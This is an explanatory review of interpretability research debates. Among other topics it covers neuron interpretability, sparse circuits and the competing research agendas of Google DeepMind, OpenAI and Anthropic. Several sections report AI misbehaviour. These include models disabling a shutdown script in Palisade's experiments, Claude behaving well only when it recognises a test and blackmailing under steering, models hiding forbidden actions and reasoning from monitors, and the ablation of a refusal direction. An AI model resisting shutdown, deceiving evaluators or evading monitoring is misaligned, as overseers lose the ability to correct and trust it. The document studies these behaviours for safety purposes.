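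Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 with modern changes to its architecture, the largest 300 times the size of the smallest. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons in these models are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still hard to interpret, so the earlier observation was correct even if superposition was the wrong explanation.

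He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts to detect related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This idea needs careful testing, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two things by a chain of associations. Watching the offshoots appear in order during training, as Cammarata did for some neurons, provides much better evidence than working out a chain afterwards. Correctly predicting the next offshoot from an early stage of training would be better still.

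#### Estimates for language models

A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. He later studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

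The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata calls his audits preliminary and says the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, provide more controlled evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. They report three main results:

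- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that any simulation could have repaired.

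The second test is fairly easy to pass on random text, since the description "days of the week" would pass for a neuron that responds only to "Tuesday". The simulation is more demanding because the rest of the network has to function using the result. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they also describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for "tornado".

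In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

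One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. A published automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name. Researchers who judged neurons only by the texts that activate them most would have missed the connection. Bolukbasi and others had found that the same method could cause the opposite error in BERT, where a neuron's top texts suggested a single concept that did not hold across datasets.

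The 1% figure does not rule out neurons with several unrelated purposes, since a neuron can add one concept at a time and still serve different purposes on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. Facts are therefore still spread across many neurons, as earlier research had suggested, but those neurons can be interpreted. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

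#### The objections

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed criticism so far. It takes the 2.9% rise in loss from Goodfire's experiment as a fixed limit and measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. Larger models need more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
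|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining how the largest Gemma model chooses a single token would still require accounting for 286,000 neurons, even if each one is simple.

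The team also found that Goodfire's figure depends on not ablating the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better way of ranking them lowers this to 12%. These results count against an optimistic reading of sparsity, but inneratom-ai have not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

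Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts part of Cammarata's conclusion but limits it to MLPs. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If she is right, evidence about neurons cannot settle whether superposition exists elsewhere in the same model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. For example, a network could represent features as perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons, and each neuron would then respond to several features even though nothing was compressed.

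Older evidence also supports taking neurons apart. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But 高 reports that Cammarata's team found SAE features tended to respond to a wider range of inputs than the original neurons. Both results may be right, since an SAE can divide one neuron's responses usefully and blur another's.

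Others doubt how much the essay establishes. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC, who writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that nobody can say whether it applies to leading labs' models with unpublished architectures.

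Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly true, because researchers can name a neuron without explaining the computation it belongs to. For example, they can describe many of the neurons in ARC's own 432-parameter network but still can't work out the network's accuracy from those descriptions.

For now, the case against the car-and-dog circuit is stronger than the case for clean networks in general. The case against the circuit concerns a specific example, explains how the mistake arose, and comes from someone who helped make the original claim. The broader conclusion relies on preliminary audits whose criteria the auditors chose themselves.

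### What kind of mistake each one was

The table sorts the six cases by their main fault and gives the check that exposed it.

| Finding | Main fault | Revealing check |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers store facts | Wrong inference from a sound result | Edit the same facts at other layers |
| BERT neurons have simple meanings | Dataset artefact | Collect top sentences from other kinds of text |
| A successful subspace patch locates a variable | Intervention artefact | Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore |
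| The name circuit is 87% faithful | Intervention artefact | Change the ablation |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Overgeneralisation | Remove each kind of head without the overlap |
| InceptionV1 hides a car among dog neurons | Wrong inference from a sound result | Look for a later neuron that reads the car |

The peak in causal tracing was partly an artefact of noise, as the pictures that made InceptionV1's neurons look like dog detectors were partly an artefact of its training images. The car circuit became evidence for a theory about neural networks in general, although it was a single example from one vision model.

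Researchers could have run most of these checks when the original work appeared. Editing a fact at other layers, for instance, needed only the same tool and more computing time. The check on induction heads is the exception, because function-vector heads had not yet been described in 2022, so researchers could not have known to separate the two kinds.

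## The dispute over what should guide interpretability research

Researchers in most of machine learning find out quickly when an idea is bad, because it fails to raise a public score. Someone who builds image classifiers can try dozens of ideas with weak statistics and still make progress, since testing accuracy on new images exposes the failures. Zach Furman argues that interpretability researchers have inherited these habits without the score that makes them safe. No score measures how well researchers understand a network, so a mistaken explanation can last until somebody runs a harder test.

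Furman concludes that researchers have to design their own safeguards by asking, before they publish, where they could be fooling themselves and what concrete test would reveal it. He suggests starting from the standards of physics or neuroscience, but considers the right method an open question. A weakness of this advice is that the person who chooses the test usually hopes the finding will pass it. Other researchers have proposed feedback that depends less on the individual researcher's judgment, but they disagree about where it should come from.

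### A goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether engineers can use them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a version of this view in December 2025, when it announced that it had stopped aiming to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team credits Casper and others with making similar points earlier.

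The team mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well for humanity. Because nobody can test a method on such systems yet, the team chooses an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, such as finding the hidden goals of powerful future models. It then chooses a proxy task that researchers can attempt today, such as finding a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

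They should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and invent a new method only if those fail. This rule comes partly from the team's disappointment with SAEs. The team also found that self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and it sees no sign that networks designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to replace leading models.

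The team uses "task" to cover successful predictions about interventions as well as benchmarks. For example, its members had claimed that a single direction in activation space controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. If so, ablating that direction should make the models comply, and it does. The team wants the predicted outcome to be something other than an interpretability measurement. In its view, showing that a steering vector makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that an SAE latent has some causal effect and a plausible description.

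Research like this is hypothesis-driven. For example, in a project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. They guessed that the extra training had mainly taught the model *when* to backtrack, since the base model could already do so.

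To test this, they let the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer the base model into backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If the extra training had mostly taught new skills, the combination should have done little better than the base model alone.

A prediction can also be too easy to confirm. In another project, researchers found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a model knew any facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made models invent answers instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Many other vectors could disrupt a model's answers in the same way, but Google DeepMind considers the result informative because the researchers found the latents without reference to whether models refused to answer.

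In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda separates two purposes of a proxy task. Its objective outcome helps researchers check that a finding is true, and its link to an intermediate goal makes the finding more likely to be useful. A correct prediction about an attention head in GPT-2 small could serve the first purpose without the second. The team therefore asks for a stronger justification for projects on tiny models, whose quirks may not carry over to larger ones.

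### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

Google DeepMind's main example of starting with simple methods involves no access to a model's internals. It uses an experiment that Palisade Research introduced, in which a model solves a series of maths problems by typing commands and learns that its machine will shut down before it has finished. The model can find and disable the shutdown script, and some models do so even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

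One explanation for these models' resistance to shutdown is that they want to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes another, based on the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting. Gemini seemed to regard the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. If so, the resistance should disappear when the prompt says that allowing the shutdown takes priority over the problems. When the researchers added that instruction, Gemini always complied.

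The result is evidence against a self-preservation drive strong enough to override a clear instruction, at least in this model and setting. Gemini could still have a weaker drive that gives way to such an instruction, since it would comply in that case too.

Evidence from other models is more mixed. Palisade's original report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes increasingly emphatic prompts, the last of which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, and the models differed greatly in how often they resisted. They were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds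 developers' standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If the models were only unsure which instruction had priority, we would expect the opposite, because the system prompt normally carries more authority.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resist even with the clarified prompt. It speculates that they treat the script as a coding puzzle, but it cannot investigate because the models' weights are private. The explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro passed a good test, but the behaviour may have a different cause in other models.

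The team no longer thinks that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. In this case the rigour came from comparing two hypotheses and changing the prompt in a way that could have refuted one of them. But the team found its hypothesis in reasoning that Gemini had written down, and a model that did not write out its reasoning would have been much harder to investigate this way.

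### Steering a model that recognises tests

The team's other main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it identified a situation as a test, so the score no longer measured how it would behave in ordinary use.

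Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. They computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about a test and on a prompt about a real conversation, and subtracted it while the model worked. The model then behaved badly in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind points out that a single pair of prompts was enough to find the vector and that SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

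The 8% figure has two possible explanations. Steering may have revealed how the model behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test, or the vector may have caused the misbehaviour itself because it contained something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doubts the second explanation but considers it important to check. One control would be to steer the model equally strongly with vectors unrelated to tests. If those produced as much misbehaviour, the 8% would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real.

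Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. These vectors may have removed only the remarks about tests and left intact the model's belief that it was being tested. Or they may have removed the belief, in which case the vectors that did produce blackmail had some further effect. The model's silence about tests is therefore a poor measure of whether the steering has worked.

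The example also shows how optimising a score can make it misleading. If a team chose the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour would no longer measure the model's own tendencies. Researchers can safely choose the vector that best suppresses the model's awareness that it is being tested, provided they ignore the rate of misbehaviour when choosing.

### When to bring in the test

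Lindsey agrees that objective tasks are useful, but mainly as a final check. According to Google DeepMind, his five-person team usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is happening. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use.

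A project led by Christina Lu started with an even vaguer question, "What is the Assistant?", about the character that a chat model plays. After a month or two without a definite goal, the researchers noticed that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to represent this character. They only then arrived at an objective test, which was whether holding the model to a high value on this direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have made no progress if the team had insisted on a proxy task from the start.

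Google DeepMind still recommends that most researchers stop after about two weeks of free exploration and look for a task that could validate what they have found. If they find none, they should switch to another approach or explore for one more fixed period. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can follow looser rules because that team has good judgment and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

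A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected to this kind of planning altogether. He argued that curiosity drives the most important discoveries and that people can rarely predict their uses. Newton and Darwin could not have said how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

Google DeepMind replies that this may be true and that part of the field should work this way. Its researchers disagree about how large that part should be, but they expect curiosity-driven work to attract more people than it should because researchers enjoy it. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle the matter, because they are famous successes and don't show how many curious people spent years on questions that led nowhere. Google DeepMind's own examples have the same limitation, since they are also successes.

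### The case for understanding networks completely

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in a personal capacity. He agrees that a field needs good empirical feedback but argues that this feedback doesn't have to come from practical tasks, because the attempt to understand networks completely has its own metrics.

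One metric tests explanations of features. Researchers use an explanation to simulate when a feature is active, replace the real activations with the simulated ones, and check whether the model still performs as well. Another metric tests circuits with causal scrubbing or a stricter successor. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone has thought of.

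A metric on which everything scores zero cannot show which of two methods is better. Gao therefore proposes using weaker metrics for now and replacing them with stricter ones as results improve. He worries that researchers have little reason to adopt stricter metrics, since the results may look no more impressive than older ones, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour. Tigges and colleagues' simulation of neurons from their descriptions was a limited form of the first metric because it covered only strong activations. Gao's full test would require explanations that could replace the model's activations in general.

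Gao gives two reasons for wanting full understanding when partial understanding is already useful. First, some questions are hard to settle from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming (behaving well only to further some hidden aim). He compares current methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, where a programmer can see the program's whole state and may discover several false assumptions at once. Second, future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

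#### Networks with most of their weights removed

Gao's best example is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which he co-wrote. He and his colleagues trained transformers while forcing most of the weights to zero, so each part of the network could connect to only a few others. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller, on average, than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well.

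The circuits could do the tasks when the researchers ablated the rest of the network. Ablating only the circuits severely reduced performance, which is evidence that the rest of the network held no complete backup.

Gao compares this with Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. They also passed a somewhat stricter test. Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside them with averages over the whole training text instead of over similar sentences, which left more of the computation to the circuits.

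However, the comparison is between different kinds of network. Wang and colleagues explained part of an existing model, while Gao and colleagues trained new ones to be easier to explain. To connect the two kinds, Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. A mixture of layers from both models could then process text and still predict the next word well. Gao hopes that researchers can use bridges to explain small parts of ordinary models.

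He also admits that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), nonetheless found that a substantial share of the weights left in such models appeared to have an interpretable role, a far larger share than in dense models. Explaining individual weights is a harder standard to meet than explaining a circuit on one task, because one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

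#### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

Gao accepts that this way of training cannot itself scale to leading models. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to learn from it how to make the next one.

The main objection in the comments on his essay is that full understanding is impossible, because large models contain more detail than a person can hold in mind. A defender could aim only for answers more reliable than those of practical methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this aim, but came to think that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make it hard to achieve in practice. He also sees little reason to call such a modest aim ambitious.

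He would still like the work to continue, because it may produce new tools and may carry over to very different AI systems. Another commenter defended it by arguing that practical methods are limited. If developers use a signal inside a model to guide its training, they also favour models in which the signal is hidden. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of a problem and might be harder for a model to evade. Nobody has shown that it would be harder to evade, because no one has yet understood a large model well enough to try.

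### Experimenting on the network itself

Cammarata also wants to study networks in depth, but he objects to the approach that much of the field has taken. By his account, these researchers assume that the network has mixed its features together and train a second model, such as an SAE, to separate them. They then spend their time refining the second model's reconstruction objective and rarely look at the original network. He favors looking directly at a network's neurons and connections, watching data flow through them, and running many quick experiments, now often with AI agents.

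He says the field began with direct experiments and turned to reconstruction because neurons seemed hopelessly tangled. His best example is InceptionV1, where he now thinks bad tools and an outdated architecture caused most of the apparent tangle. If he is right, researchers don't need to train and score a second model. They would get faster feedback, because an experiment on a neuron tests a claim about the network itself, while an SAE latent may reflect how the SAE was trained.

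He also warns against optimising his own estimate of how many neurons have one main job. He included the estimate because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

Findings about individual neurons may still fall short of the field's original goals. testingthewaters compares the findings with those goals, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in untested situations. Researchers label a neuron by looking at texts they have already run through the model. Even an accurate label does not guarantee that they can predict what many neurons will do together on an unfamiliar input.

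### Training a model to do the explaining

Jacob Steinhardt partly disagrees with both Google DeepMind and Gao. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, he argues that practical methods pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones. He also argues that full human understanding of networks is a very indirect goal and may be impossible. He proposes training AI assistants to understand other models.

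The assistant would learn from a task that requires some knowledge of a network's internal structure to do well, such as predicting the results of interventions or finding neurons whose removal turns off a given behaviour. Steinhardt expects that with enough data, it would come to understand the network better than people do. Its designers would also have to make it present what it had learned in a form people can use.

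His example is a system called a Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses the list to predict what the model will write or to answer a user's questions about the model. The list is the decoder's only source of information about the activations, so people can inspect it to see what an answer is based on.

This approach turns a test into a training objective, which can weaken the test. A correct prediction about an intervention is good evidence for an explanation partly because the explanation was not designed to produce it. An assistant trained on thousands of interventions may predict similar ones by matching patterns, so researchers would need to test it on kinds of intervention it has never seen. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can check, or for helping people answer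 questions correctly.

#### Descriptions that may go beyond the activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool from Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative during training in tests on three Claude models.

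Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those with the baseline methods.

A 2026 critique of Google DeepMind's position uses this tool as its main example. The critic distinguishes two ways to judge research: by what it teaches people about a model, and by whether it improves some practical measure. Google DeepMind hopes to do both, but the critic expects the practical measure to win, because working with a model's internals takes extra effort and has to compete with simpler methods that avoid it. Projects would then continue only if they beat the simpler methods, whether or not they explained anything.

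Written descriptions of activations are supposed to show this happening. But nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the first copy of the model may infer things that the activation does not contain. The tool's developers acknowledge both problems. A monitor based on such descriptions could wrongly report that a model was thinking about a test.

This objection is fair when applied to calling the descriptions mechanistic explanations, but weaker when applied to using them, since they beat the baselines in the auditing benchmark and the researchers checked important findings in other ways. Google DeepMind partly answers the general worry by insisting on comparisons with simple methods mainly when a project contributes a new method. When a project contributes an explanation, Google DeepMind asks for predictions that come true, and in the project on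 reasoning models it considered comparisons with other methods fairly unimportant. Funders and reviewers may be less careful about this distinction, but the critic offers no data on which projects survive.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known advocate of explaining networks fully. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes how models think at different levels of detail.

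One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have done things their developers did not want, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Someone has to find out why and explain it publicly. These investigations often depend on knowing a model's reasoning when it acted, which its behaviour may not reveal.

Another reason is that models have become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle with its favourite simple method, reading Gemini's reasoning. This trend makes that method less dependable and gives researchers more reason to look at activations.

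The team had also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating activations into text was proving easier. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind, though they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he could not point to a real success for interpretability in AI safety. For example, when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI noticed the behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations to do this. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mostly on having people and AI systems try to make it misbehave. He would also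 invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected such tests to start failing as models and their uses changed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading score of 0% was a failure of that kind, and steering helped to correct it. Anthropic's announcement suggests that the need Potts foresaw has arrived before long-term research could produce results. The announcement is weaker evidence about whether full understanding is possible, since a company with urgent problems would have reason to move people to work on them either way.

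### Disagreements about evidence, usefulness and timing

Some of these disputes are about facts, and further experiments could narrow them. The table gives four examples.

| Disputed question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do most neurons in large models have one main job? | Raters who do not know the hypothesis judge randomly chosen neurons by criteria fixed in advance. |
| Could weight-sparse training become affordable for leading models? | Researchers measure its extra cost at several model sizes. |
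| Do written descriptions of activations report only what is there? | Researchers change an activation in a known way and check whether the description changes to match. |
| Do comparisons with simple methods drive out work on understanding? | Someone follows a set of projects and records why each one continued or stopped. |

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Gao and Google DeepMind judge the present state of the field similarly. Gao says that every technique scores zero on the strictest metrics, and Google DeepMind says that near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach. The disagreement is largely about how long to wait for results. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. The commenter who defended Gao thought he would mostly agree with sceptics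 about how far current projects have got, but he would call a project promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

Google DeepMind's recommendation is also about what the next researcher to join the field should work on, not what everyone in it should. The team wants attempts at full understanding to continue as one approach among several. How many people should work on each approach depends partly on how many already do, and the team says it finds this hard to judge.

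People also want different things from an explanation. Potts would like the field to rely less on AI safety as its purpose, and points out that the field is opening up new research in linguistics and cognitive science. An account of how a small model handles grammar could be valuable to a linguist but of no use to someone investigating a cyberattack. Google DeepMind accepts that researchers with purely scientific aims have less need for a safety goal, but thinks they should still test any insights on an objective task.
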